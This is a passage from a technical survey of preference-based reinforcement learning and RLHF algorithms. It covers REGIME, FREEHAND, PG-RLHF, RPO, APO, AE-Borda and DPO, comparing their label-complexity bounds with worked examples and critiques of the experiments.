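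Once the labels arrive, the two contests determine both weights. If "both" beats "idle" 79% of the time, the reward of two clean rooms plus one watered plant is 1.3. If "clean" beats "water" 67% of the time, two clean rooms are worth 0.7 more than a watered plant. A clean room is therefore worth 0.5 and a watered plant 0.3. Estimating win rates this precisely takes many labels per contest, which REGIME gets by returning to both pairs over its $N$ turns.

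Since REGIME's trajectories don't depend on preferences, a second judge with different ones could label the same set. Unlike LPbRL, REGIME never drops a policy because it appears to perform badly. It may run terrible policies because they are informative, which is acceptable if only the final policy matters.

To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, REGIME needs on the order of $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, leaving out the horizon and the bounds on the features and weights. The number of states doesn't appear in this bound. Zhan and colleagues calculate that LPbRL needs $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because it needs one for every pair of trajectories it runs. REGIME runs as many pairs, but it needs no labels for those it uses to learn the transitions.

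REGIME's proportional saving in labels over LPbRL depends on how hard the judge is to learn compared with the environment. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the label count is 250,000 for REGIME and 1.85 million for LPbRL when reward gaps are up to 1, and 225 million and 227 million when they are up to 5. In the second case, the term $\kappa^2d^2$ accounts for nearly all of the labels in both methods, and REGIME's remaining advantage is that people can label in parallel without holding up training.

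Zhan and colleagues extend the result to linear MDPs, where learning the full transition model could again take a number of samples that grows with the number of states. REGIME uses the model only to compute average features, so they estimate these directly. A policy's average for feature $j$ at step $h$ is its value under an artificial reward equal to feature $j$ at step $h$ and zero at every other step, and standard regression methods can estimate this value. The number of labels stays at $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$. The number of trajectories grows as a higher power of $d$ but no longer depends on the number of states.

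They also propose a way to avoid the exponential factor $\kappa$. The judge compares two actions in the same state by how much reward each would lead to if the robot acted perfectly from then on. The corresponding factor then depends on the largest loss from a single wrong action. In a task with 100 steps and rewards of up to 1 per step, trajectory comparisons can involve gaps of 100 and a $\kappa$ of about $10^{43}$. If a good policy can always recover from one mistake while losing at most 2 in reward, the factor for actions is about 10. However, the judge must know how the task would go if the robot acted perfectly.

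REGIME does little to reduce computation. It still searches for the pair of policies that maximises an uncertainty measure, the same kind of search that makes LPbRL impractical, and Wu and Sun criticise it for this.

### When the pairs are already fixed

The same group's other 2023 paper, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), concerns a learner that can't choose its trajectories at all. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, receives a fixed dataset of labelled pairs. It keeps the set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions that explain the labels nearly as well as the best fit does, and returns the policy with the best worst case:

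$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(J(\pi;r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\big).$$

The subtracted term is the average reward of a reference set of trajectories, usually one side of the dataset. It is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

Suppose the robot's dataset contains only comparisons of "both" with "idle". FREEHAND chooses "both", since every surviving reward function puts it 1.3 ahead of "idle", whereas "clean" alone might be worth nothing. If the plants are plastic and watering them ruins the shelf, "clean" is the best routine, but there is no way to learn this from the dataset. FREEHAND is therefore guaranteed to compete only with policies that the data cover. REGIME collects data that cover all directions, so it can plan with the best-fitting reward and aim for the best policy overall. FREEHAND's advantage is that it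 allows general reward functions, including neural networks and rewards for whole trajectories. Its planning step is hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint on $r$ with a penalty in practice.

### Policy gradients, and why few labels might be enough

All these algorithms compute a best policy for an estimated model or value function. RLHF for language models instead improves a policy gradually with PPO. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, analyse a method closer to that practice. Their algorithm, PG-RLHF, extends a 2020 policy-gradient method with exploration, PC-PG, which observes the rewards. Episodes end with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, where $\gamma$ is now a discount factor, so they last about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The algorithm runs in $N$ phases:

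1. Run the current policy to see which features it visits, and add these visits to a record of everywhere that past policies have been, called the policy cover.
2. Collect $M_{\text{HF}}$ comparisons. One trajectory in each pair comes from a past policy that starts somewhere in the cover, and the other from a fixed baseline policy.
3. Fit a linear reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
4. With this reward held fixed, make $T$ policy-gradient updates. Each uses $M_{\text{SGD}}$ fresh rollouts of the current policy to estimate how good its actions are, and shifts probability towards the better ones.

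The rollouts in step 4 also start from the cover, so the policy trains in states it would rarely reach on its own. An action earns a bonus of $1/(1-\gamma)$ if its features are rare in the cover, which is as much as an entire episode of perfect behaviour earns. Because the bonus applies to single actions rather than trajectories, ordinary policy-gradient updates can optimise it without searching over pairs of policies.

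The shortfall of the final policy is a sum of error terms. Leaving out most other factors, they scale as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + \frac{1}{M_{\text{SGD}}^{1/4}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{M_{\text{HF}}^{1/4}} + \frac1N,$$

plus a term for how badly a linear function fits the policy's value, which is zero in tabular problems and linear MDPs. The fourth roots are slow, since halving the error from the labels takes 16 times as many of them.

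Du and colleagues use this to explain why RLHF needs few labels. They set $M_{\text{HF}} \approx M_{\text{SGD}}$ because the errors from rollouts and labels shrink at the same rate. Each phase then uses $M_{\text{HF}}$ labels and about $T M_{\text{SGD}}$ rollouts, so the ratio of labels to rollouts is about $1/T$. With $T = 100$ policy updates per reward model, the ratio is 1%, in line with Christiano and colleagues' figure of under 1%. People only have to teach the reward, which the learner can reuse for any number of updates.

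The structural point is sound, but the number depends on dropping $\kappa$. For the label error in the bound to match the rollout error, $M_{\text{HF}}$ has to exceed $M_{\text{SGD}}$ by a factor proportional to $\kappa^2$. Ignoring the remaining constants, $\kappa^2$ is about 25 for reward gaps of up to 1 and 22,500 for gaps of up to 5. With 100 updates per phase, the labels could then easily outnumber the rollouts. The bound probably overstates the dependence on $\kappa$, so the explanation may be right, but the theorem alone doesn't establish it.

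Du and colleagues' experiment has a similar limitation. The environment, Bidirectional Lock, has 22 states and 5 actions. The best policy takes the same "good" action every time, which usually leads through a chain of unrewarded states to a reward of 1. Wrong actions lead to a chain with a final reward of 0.3, or to states that give a reward of 0.02 each. Over 50 runs, PG-RLHF performed about as well as PC-PG with the true rewards. With 50, 100 or 200 updates per phase, the number of labels was about 1%, 0.5% or 0.25% of the number of trajectories, but these ratios follow from settings fixed before the runs. Each run used 75,000 comparisons, which is few only relative to millions of rollouts. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, they would take one person between 63 and 104 hours. The experiment also had no version without the exploration bonus, so it doesn't show how much exploration contributed.

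PG-RLHF and the InstructGPT recipe both use a Bradley-Terry reward model, improve the policy on its own samples, and make many policy updates for each reward model. They differ in exploration, since InstructGPT's PPO has no novelty bonus and starts every episode from a prompt. The equivalent of PG-RLHF's policy cover would be to continue partial responses written by earlier versions of the model, which is feasible but not part of the recipe. PG-RLHF also lacks the KL penalty that keeps InstructGPT's policy near a reference policy, and it collects new labels in every phase. Its guarantee therefore has little bearing on PPO with a reward model fitted once, where the comparisons may never cover parts of the response space.

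A second version, NN-PG-RLHF, uses two-layer neural networks for the policy, value and reward. Its bound includes an approximation error that shrinks as $m^{-1/16}$ in the network's width $m$, so halving that error requires a network about 65,000 times as wide. But other terms in the bound grow with $m$.

### Randomised exploration with batches of labels

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine Wu and Sun's noise with a selection rule like Zhan and colleagues'. They explain that the optimistic search is hard because it maximises a convex function over policies' visit frequencies, a type of problem that is NP-hard in general. They also cite a 2021 result by Efroni and colleagues that the search is intractable even in tabular problems with known transitions.

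Their basic algorithm, RPO, fits linear reward weights to the comparisons, adds normal noise to the weights, and uses any reinforcement learning algorithm that can find a near-optimal policy for the resulting reward. RPO then compares a trajectory from that policy with one from the previous policy. It works with any transitions that the reinforcement learning algorithm can handle. The proof shows that the noisy reward is optimistic enough with probability at least 8.5% in each round. Regret is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so it grows with the number of features $d$ as $d^{3/2}$, compared with $d^3$ in Wu and Sun's bound. For 10 features, these factors are about 32 and 1,000.

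The bound is better partly because it omits the losses incurred while the reinforcement learning algorithm trains, and counts only those of the two policies compared in each round. Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI has no separate training phase, so its bound covers everything it does in the environment. PR-LSVI also learns no transition model and has a query rule, although Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe it as model-based and lacking active query selection.

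RPO has a second mode for when only the final policy matters. It centres the noise on zero instead of on the estimated weights, so the policies it tries depend only on what was compared earlier, not on the labels. In principle, all the labels could then be collected at the end, as in REGIME, although RPO as written collects them in every round. This mode needs on the order of $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Das and colleagues had proved a similar guarantee in 2024 for choosing which prompts to label. For 10 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving out constants, logarithms and the horizon, the two bounds compare as follows.

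| Largest reward gap | $\kappa$ | REGIME, $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | RPO, $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 225 million | 15 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 4.8 trillion | 2.2 billion |

REGIME's bound is better only when $\kappa$ is smaller than $d$. RPO's bound has an extra factor of $d$, as is usual for methods that explore with random noise, because the proof requires the noise to be wider than the confidence set. RPO also does not search over pairs of policies.

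A refined version, LRPO-OD, collects trajectory pairs in batches and requests labels only when a batch contains enough new information. It measures information by the determinant of the matrix $V$ of compared differences, which grows when the differences are large and point in different directions. When the determinant, counting the unlabelled pairs, has grown by a set factor $1+C$, the algorithm selects pairs from the batch one by one, each time taking the pair that raises the determinant most (a criterion called D-optimal design). It stops once the selected pairs provide as much information as labelling every pair in the batch once.

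Suppose the household robot has a batch of four pairs: "both" against "idle", "clean" against "water", and "both" against "clean" twice. Labelling all four would raise the determinant from 1 to 45. The greedy rule takes the first two pairs, which gives 27, and then repeats "both" against "idle", which gives 48, so three labels produce a higher determinant than all four pairs. This calculation counts the repeated question as new evidence, which is doubtful if the person remembers their first answer.

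Batching increases the regret bound by only a constant factor, and it limits how often training has to wait for people. With 10 features, $C = 1$ and normalised features, 10,000 rounds need at most about 100 batches. Ye and colleagues' algorithm also collects labels for a large batch of pairs in each round, though it doesn't aim for low regret, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' description of their method as the first parallel labelling in online PbRL is too broad. The theorem doesn't guarantee that fewer labels are needed, because by Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound, regret of order $\sqrt T$ still takes on the order of $T$ labels in the worst case.

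The experiments suggest that the worst case is uncommon, at least in one easy task. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated cart that must balance a pole. They ran 30 steps of PPO in each of 30 rounds and generated preferences from the task's built-in reward. RPO compared five pairs per round, so it used at most 150 labels, while PPO with the true reward used 4.9 million reward observations. Over 10 runs, all versions came close to PPO's performance, and LRPO-OD did best with clearly fewer labels than the others. The mode that aims only at the final policy performed poorly during training, as the theory predicts, but was competitive at the end.

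The gap between 150 labels and the hundreds of thousands in the bounds shows that the bounds are loose for simple tasks. The comparison did not include a learner without noise, and a cart-pole task needs little exploration, so the results support query selection more strongly than randomised exploration. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues propose testing harder tasks, and labels from people or language models, next.

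## Choosing which prompts to label: Das et al. (2024)

The algorithms so far choose which trajectories to compare, but the environment sets the starting state of each episode. In language model training, the starting state is a prompt, and the developer chooses which prompts the labellers see. Most developers draw them at random from a large pool. In *Provably Sample Efficient RLHF via Active Preference Optimization*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) ask whether random sampling is good enough. Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), chooses the prompt and both responses for each comparison.

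They treat a whole response as one action and assume that the reward is linear in $d$ known features, $r(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot\theta^\star$. The features could come from a pretrained language model without its last layer, in which case $\theta^\star$ holds the weights of a new last layer. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. After $T$ labels the learner outputs a policy $\pi_T$, and Das and colleagues measure its shortfall on whichever prompt it handles worst:

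$$R(T) = \max_x \Big(\max_y r(x,y) - r(x,\pi_T(x))\Big).$$

Bad responses that the labellers see along the way don't count, so the learner can explore freely.

### How APO picks a question

Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the weights to all past answers by maximum likelihood, $\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_s -\log\sigma(z_s\cdot\theta)$. Here $z_s$ is the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison $s$, and $\theta$ may not exceed a known length.
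2. Add up what the past comparisons have revealed in the matrix $H = \lambda I + \sum_s \sigma'(z_s\cdot\hat\theta)\, z_s z_s^\top$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve.
3. For every prompt $x$ and every pair of responses to it, compute the uncertainty $b(x,y,y') = \|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\|_{H^{-1}}$.
4. Ask the judge about the prompt and pair with the largest $b$.

After the last round, APO averages its weight estimates from all rounds. The final policy gives each prompt the response with the highest reward under that average.

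LPbRL and REGIME also look for the comparison with the largest uncertainty, but they are impractical because they search over pairs of policies. APO only searches a list of comparisons. A pool of 1,000 prompts with 8 responses each contains 28,000 pairs, which a computer can score quickly. Someone has to write or sample the responses first, though, because no list could hold every response a language model might give.

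The matrix $H$ also differs from LPbRL's $V$, which counts all comparisons equally, by giving less weight to comparisons whose outcome the fitted model predicts confidently. Suppose labellers have judged 100 pairs that differ only in spelling and 100 that differ only in tone. Correct spelling is worth 5 units of reward, and the labellers barely care about tone. The slope is 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and 0.25 at a gap of zero, so the spelling labels contribute 0.66 to $H$ and the tone labels 25. If $\lambda$ is negligible, the uncertainty is about 1.2 for spelling and 0.2 for tone, so APO selects another spelling pair to label.

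### When random prompts fail

Das and colleagues prove that a learner that draws prompts at random can end up with a large shortfall, however it picks the two responses. Their construction has $N$ prompts with two responses each, and two features, which we call detail and accuracy. We take $N = 1{,}001$.

On 1,000 ordinary prompts, the better response has one more unit of detail and the same accuracy, so the feature difference is $(1, 0)$. On one odd prompt, the better response is less detailed but more accurate, and the difference is $(-0.5,\ 0.87)$. The true weights are $\theta^\star = (6.9,\ 12.0)$, so the better response's reward is higher by 6.9 on every prompt, and a Bradley-Terry judge prefers it 99.9% of the time.

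With $T = 20$ random prompts, the chance that all 20 are ordinary is $(1000/1001)^{20}$, or 98%. If they are, the chance that all 20 labels favour the better response is also 98%. The chance of both is at least 96%.

In that case the learner's data contain 20 wins for detail and nothing else. The maximum-likelihood fit puts all the permitted weight on detail, which gives $\hat\theta = (13.8,\ 0)$. This estimate ranks the responses correctly on every ordinary prompt. On the odd prompt it scores the better response 6.9 below the worse one, so the policy picks the worse one and loses 6.9.

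The theorem describes this loss as a constant that doesn't shrink with the number of samples, but the reward scale in the construction grows with the number of prompts. The weights have length $2\ln(N-1)$, and the loss is $\ln(N-1)$. Das and colleagues need this growth so that all the labels agree with high probability, which forces the fit into the corner. With a gap of 1 instead of 6.9, the chance that 20 labels agree is only 0.2%, and the proof no longer works. The learner would probably still fail, though. With mixed labels on ordinary prompts, the data would still contain no information about accuracy, and a fit that prefers small weights would leave the accuracy weight at zero. The learner would then choose wrongly on the odd prompt, with a loss of 1.

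A more serious limitation is that the theorem measures loss on the worst prompt. A loss of 6.9 on one prompt in 1,001 is an average loss of 0.007, which no user would notice. The worst prompt matters if the rare question is about a drug overdose, but hardly at all if it is about limericks. The theorem also assumes far fewer labels than prompts. With 3,000 random draws, the sample would include that one prompt about 95% of the time.

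APO does well on this example. All pairs are equally uncertain at the start, so it may begin with an ordinary prompt. The judge's answer lowers the uncertainty about detail, which leaves the odd prompt as the most uncertain, so APO selects it next. If the judge prefers the better response both times, the fit to those two answers is exactly $\theta^\star$, because the best weights of the permitted length lie midway between the two feature differences.

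### The price of near-certain comparisons

The guarantee for APO is that, with high probability,

$$R(T) \lesssim d\sqrt{\kappa/T},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the length of $\theta^\star$. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels. As before, $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve.

It reflects how little we learn from a lopsided comparison. Estimating a gap of 5 to a given precision takes about 38 times as many labels as estimating a gap near zero, and a gap of 10 takes about 5,500 times as many. The table shows what the bound implies for $d = 10$ and a shortfall of 0.1.

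| Largest reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | $\kappa$ | Labels, $\kappa d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 220 million |

REGIME's bound contains $\kappa^2$, so for a largest gap of 5 it asks for 150 times as many labels. REGIME handles tasks with many steps, however, and APO handles only one. Das and colleagues get the smaller power from a tighter confidence set, which uses the fact that the logistic curve's slope changes gradually. They believe that the remaining $\sqrt\kappa$ is unavoidable as long as one measures the shortfall in reward rather than in win probability, but they don't prove it. (Later exploration methods do remove the exponential dependence on the reward range.)

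The upper bound is uninformative for the example with the odd prompt. Reward gaps there could be as large as 13.8, so $\kappa$ is about a million. With 20 labels, the bound on the shortfall is about 450, while the worst possible policy has a shortfall of 6.9. A larger pool doesn't help, because $\kappa$ in this construction is about $N^2$, and the bound stays above the largest possible shortfall whenever there are fewer labels than prompts. The two theorems therefore never show APO beating random selection on the same problem. Showing the advantage requires following the algorithm step by step, as above, or running experiments.

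Das and colleagues also propose APO-Gen, which extends APO beyond linear rewards. It assumes a class of possible preference functions and requires only that each prompt has some response that beats or ties every other. It works much like Chen and colleagues' PbOP with one-step episodes and a free choice of starting state, and it drops a prompt once only one response could still be the best. The shortfall, now measured in win probability, shrinks as $\sqrt{d_E \log \mathcal N/T}$, where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension of the class and $\mathcal N$ is its covering number. For a linear Bradley-Terry model this becomes $\kappa d/\sqrt T$, which is $\sqrt\kappa$ times APO's bound.

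### The version that trained language models

For experiments, Das and colleagues simplified APO into a batch method called APO-RLHF. It starts from a fixed pool of prompts, each with two existing responses. Every round, it scores all the pairs by uncertainty, sends the top $B$ for labelling and updates the reward model. When the labelling budget runs out, PPO trains the policy against the final reward model.

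APO-RLHF measures uncertainty with $V$ instead of $H$ to save computation, and Das and colleagues say their guarantee still holds. But because $V$ doesn't depend on the labels and the features come from a frozen network, one could choose all the questions before collecting any labels, as REGIME does. The method also scores the pairs only once per batch, so a batch can contain many near-copies of the same uncertain pair.

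APO-RLHF actively chooses which data to label, but its labelling is not on-policy. PPO samples from the current policy, and no one labels those samples. If training pushes the policy towards responses unlike any in the pool, APO-RLHF cannot get labels for them.

The main experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model, to complete IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier as the judge in place of a human. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO-RLHF selected was more accurate on held-out pairs than one trained on a random 40%. Das and colleagues then trained two policies with PPO. One used a reward model trained on an actively selected 10% of the pairs, and the other used the best reward model from random selection, which was trained on 40%. The policy from active selection won 60% of comparisons.

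Needing only an eighth of the labels is a large reduction, but the task was easy. Sentiment is close to a single direction in the network's features, and the labels had no noise because the classifier always preferred the more positive text. A linear model probably learns more from pairs with large feature differences, which would explain the accuracy result better than the lower bound that Das and colleagues use it to illustrate. That bound concerns one rare prompt in a thousand, which would hardly affect average accuracy on held-out pairs.

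In the other experiment, they trained gemma-2b, a model with two billion parameters, on a deliberately skewed training set from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies. Active selection again beat random selection 60 to 40. Random selection from a skewed set mostly picks overrepresented examples, so the result shows that active selection can compensate for the skew. It is weaker evidence that active selection helps on an ordinary dataset.

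### Random opponents, and selection for DPO

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) treated prompt selection this way before Das and colleagues did. Their paper, *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, used the same measure of shortfall but a different kind of comparison. Their algorithm, AE-Borda, always compares a chosen response with one drawn uniformly at random. The label is 1 if the chosen response wins and 0 if it loses, so it averages to the response's Borda score, which is its chance of beating a random response to the same prompt. Ordinary regression can estimate that score, along with upper and lower confidence bounds.

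AE-Borda chooses the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses. If the best response to one prompt scores between 0.70 and 0.75, and the best response to another scores between 0.5 and 0.8, it chooses the second prompt. It then includes the response with the highest upper bound in the comparison. The shortfall again shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. In the linear case it is of order $Ld\log T/\sqrt T$, where the constant $L$ measures how large a difference in reward can accompany a small difference in Borda score.

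Das and colleagues make three objections to AE-Borda, and two hold up. They calculate that $L$ is about as large as $\kappa$, so APO's bound, which contains $\sqrt\kappa$, is better. They also object that random opponents waste labels, and a simple example confirms this. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 6 and a random one has a reward of 0. The good ones beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and telling those two rates apart takes more than 200 times as many labels as comparing the good responses directly. Their third objection is that AE-Borda is measured against the Borda winner, which they call a weaker standard than their own. With a hidden reward and a Bradley-Terry judge, the two standards are the same, because the response with the highest reward beats every other response and also has the highest Borda score.

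A uniformly random response makes even less sense for a language model, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. Mehta and colleagues therefore use the reference policy as the source of opponents, and build the selection rule into DPO. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a large batch of prompts, and sample responses to each from both the current policy and the reference policy.
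2. Estimate how often each of the current policy's responses would beat the reference policy's. For this the method uses DPO's implicit reward, which is higher the more training has raised a response's probability.
3. Repeat the calculation with random parts of the network switched off (a technique called dropout), and treat the spread of the results as uncertainty.
4. Keep the most uncertain prompts. For each, have the judge compare the response with the highest upper bound with a random opponent.
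5. Update the policy with the DPO loss on the new labels.

Unlike APO-RLHF, this method collects labels on the current policy's outputs. But it loses APO-RLHF's guarantee, because nobody has shown that dropout gives valid confidence bounds for this kind of network.

In synthetic tests with 10 random reward functions and 500 comparisons each, AE-Borda had lower regret than a version that chose responses the same way but drew prompts at random, so the improvement came from choosing the prompts. The language model tests covered eight combinations of model and dataset, with models from GPT-2 up to Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and GPT-4o judged the results against the starting model. Mehta and colleagues report that their methods can improve performance by more than 13% over the baselines, and the lead over DPO with random selection was clearest late in training. They call the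 results "somewhat noisy" because they could do only a few runs of each. On a set of quiz questions where the model should abstain rather than answer wrongly, active selection made it abstain more often when it would have been wrong, but it rarely abstained under either method. When Das and colleagues ran a version of the method on IMDb, it beat the starting model less often than APO did.

Two other papers on the problem appeared in February 2024, the same month as APO: Muldrew and colleagues' *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, which also applies active selection to DPO, and Ji, He and Gu's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*.

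### Asking only where the winner is in doubt

In the spelling example, APO requests another label on spelling because the reward gap could be 4 or 6. The correctly spelled response wins either way, so the label can't change which response the model should give. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) makes this its main criticism of APO and related methods, which choose prompts by the width of the confidence interval for a reward gap, regardless of whether the interval includes zero.

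Zhao and Jun also set a different goal. The learner must identify the better of the two responses to every prompt in their pool, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They argue that the shortfall on the worst prompt is too coarse a target, since a reward model that always finds the best of three responses has zero shortfall even if it confuses the other two.

Their simpler algorithm is greedy. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

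$$D(z) - |z\cdot\hat\theta|,$$

where $z$ is the feature difference, $z\cdot\hat\theta$ the estimated reward gap and $D(z)$ the half-width of its confidence interval. The score is positive only while the interval includes zero. If one takes the uncertainties of 1.2 and 0.2 as half-widths, spelling scores $1.2 - 5 = -3.8$ and tone about $0.2$, so the greedy rule asks about tone.

Zhao and Jun consider $d$ pairs that each involve a separate feature. The reward gap is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small gap $\varepsilon$. APO labels the pairs almost equally often, so it needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to identify the winner of the close pair. The greedy rule stops labeling a pair once its winner is clear, so it needs $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 10 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these expressions give 1,000 labels for APO and 110 for the greedy rule.

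Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. About 100 of those 110 labels go to a pair where the wrong choice lowers the reward by only 0.1. A learner that tolerates a shortfall of 0.1 wouldn't need them, and in general the new goal requires the most labels where mistakes reduce the reward least. It is better suited to a reward model that has to rank many similar responses than to a policy that only has to give a good one. The derivation also relies on a confidence interval that, as Zhao and Jun note elsewhere in the paper, is valid only if the questions don't depend on earlier answers, and the greedy rule's questions do depend on them.

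Their other algorithm has a full guarantee. It works in rounds, drops pairs whose winner is clear and divides the remaining questions so as to minimise the largest ratio of uncertainty to reward gap. The main term in its label count is

$$\rho^\star = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{\|z\|^2_{H(\lambda,\theta^\star)^{-1}}}{(z\cdot\theta^\star)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of questions that each pair receives and $H(\lambda,\theta^\star)$ is the information per question under those shares. The count therefore adapts to the problem. It is small when most pairs have a clear winner and large when many are close, whereas APO's bound depends only on the worst case. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any reliable algorithm, and $\rho^\star$ exceeds it by a factor of at most $\kappa/8$, leaving out logarithms. That is about 19 for gaps of up to 5 and 2,750 for gaps of up to 10, so "near-optimal"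 applies only when rewards stay in a narrow range.

The label count also has other terms, which can be far larger. Before the rounds begin, the algorithm needs a warm-up phase to get a rough estimate of $\theta^\star$. The formula for that phase alone gives about 3 million labels for 100 pairs with 10 features, gaps of up to 1 and $\delta = 0.05$. Zhao and Jun used five labels per feature instead in their experiments.

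Das et al. tested the greedy rule on Anthropic-HH, training only a linear reward on features from a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Over 50 runs with batches of 50 labels, the rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than APO, random selection and three other methods. D-optimal design, the criterion that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use for trajectories, did well early and then levelled off. Choosing the pairs closest to a tie lagged early and caught up later. The greedy score combines both criteria, which may explain why it did well throughout.

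Zhao and Jun then had each reward model pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three label budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on the learned reward in any of these tests, and they leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy trained on it.

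## Direct alignment and its dependence on fixed data

APO-RLHF and the InstructGPT recipe fit a reward model and then run PPO on its scores. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs and samples no responses during training.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the KL-regularised objective of RLHF, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so for one prompt $x$ and a reward $r$ they combine into one:

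$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is the reference policy with extra weight on high-reward responses. These weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper policy:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

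The objective is now $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum. Computing $\pi_r$ directly is infeasible for a language model because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

DPO avoids this sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

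Any policy can take the place of $\pi_r$ here, and the first term is then its implicit reward. The second term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. The negative log-likelihood of the labels is then a loss on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

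Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often, and judges prefer A 75% of the time. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}) = 0.75$, so the odds of A over B are $3^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the policy gives A 75% of the time, which matches the judges' preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. This is the correct solution to the KL-regularized problem, because A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's, while the KL penalty for always giving A is only $0.1\ln 2 \approx 0.07$.

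A gradient step on the loss raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. The size of the step is proportional to the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order, so pairs that it already ranks correctly with high confidence have little effect.

Most datasets contain only one label for each pair, which amounts to a 100:0 split. If the policy can fit each pair separately, the loss then keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

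$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

IPO doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, and its target for the log-odds is finite. With $\beta = 0.1$, a single label pushes the odds towards $e^5$, about 148 to 1. For the 75:25 pair, the targets of 5 and $-5$, weighted 75:25, average to 2.5, which gives odds of about 12 to 1 and a 92% share for A. The regularised game of Ye and colleagues has its equilibrium at the same share for this pair.

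### What DPO keeps from the earlier theory

DPO assumes a hidden reward and fits it by Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood, as PR-LSVI, REGIME and APO do, but it expresses the reward through the policy. It therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor the value network that PPO usually trains.

DPO also collects no new data and does not estimate uncertainty. LPbRL and APO use uncertainty to choose their comparisons, and FREEHAND uses it to learn cautiously from a fixed dataset. DPO uses only the best fit, so it favours a response with a slightly higher estimated reward even if that estimate is based on three labels and the other response's is based on three thousand. RLHF with PPO has the same weakness, since it also treats the fitted reward as correct.

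### When the two methods give the same policy

Early papers described DPO and RLHF as equivalent because both start from the same objective and the same data. The derivation supports this if three conditions hold. Each reward function the reward model can represent must correspond to a policy the language model can represent, and vice versa. Both methods must find their exact optimum. The data must also determine the rewards of all relevant responses.

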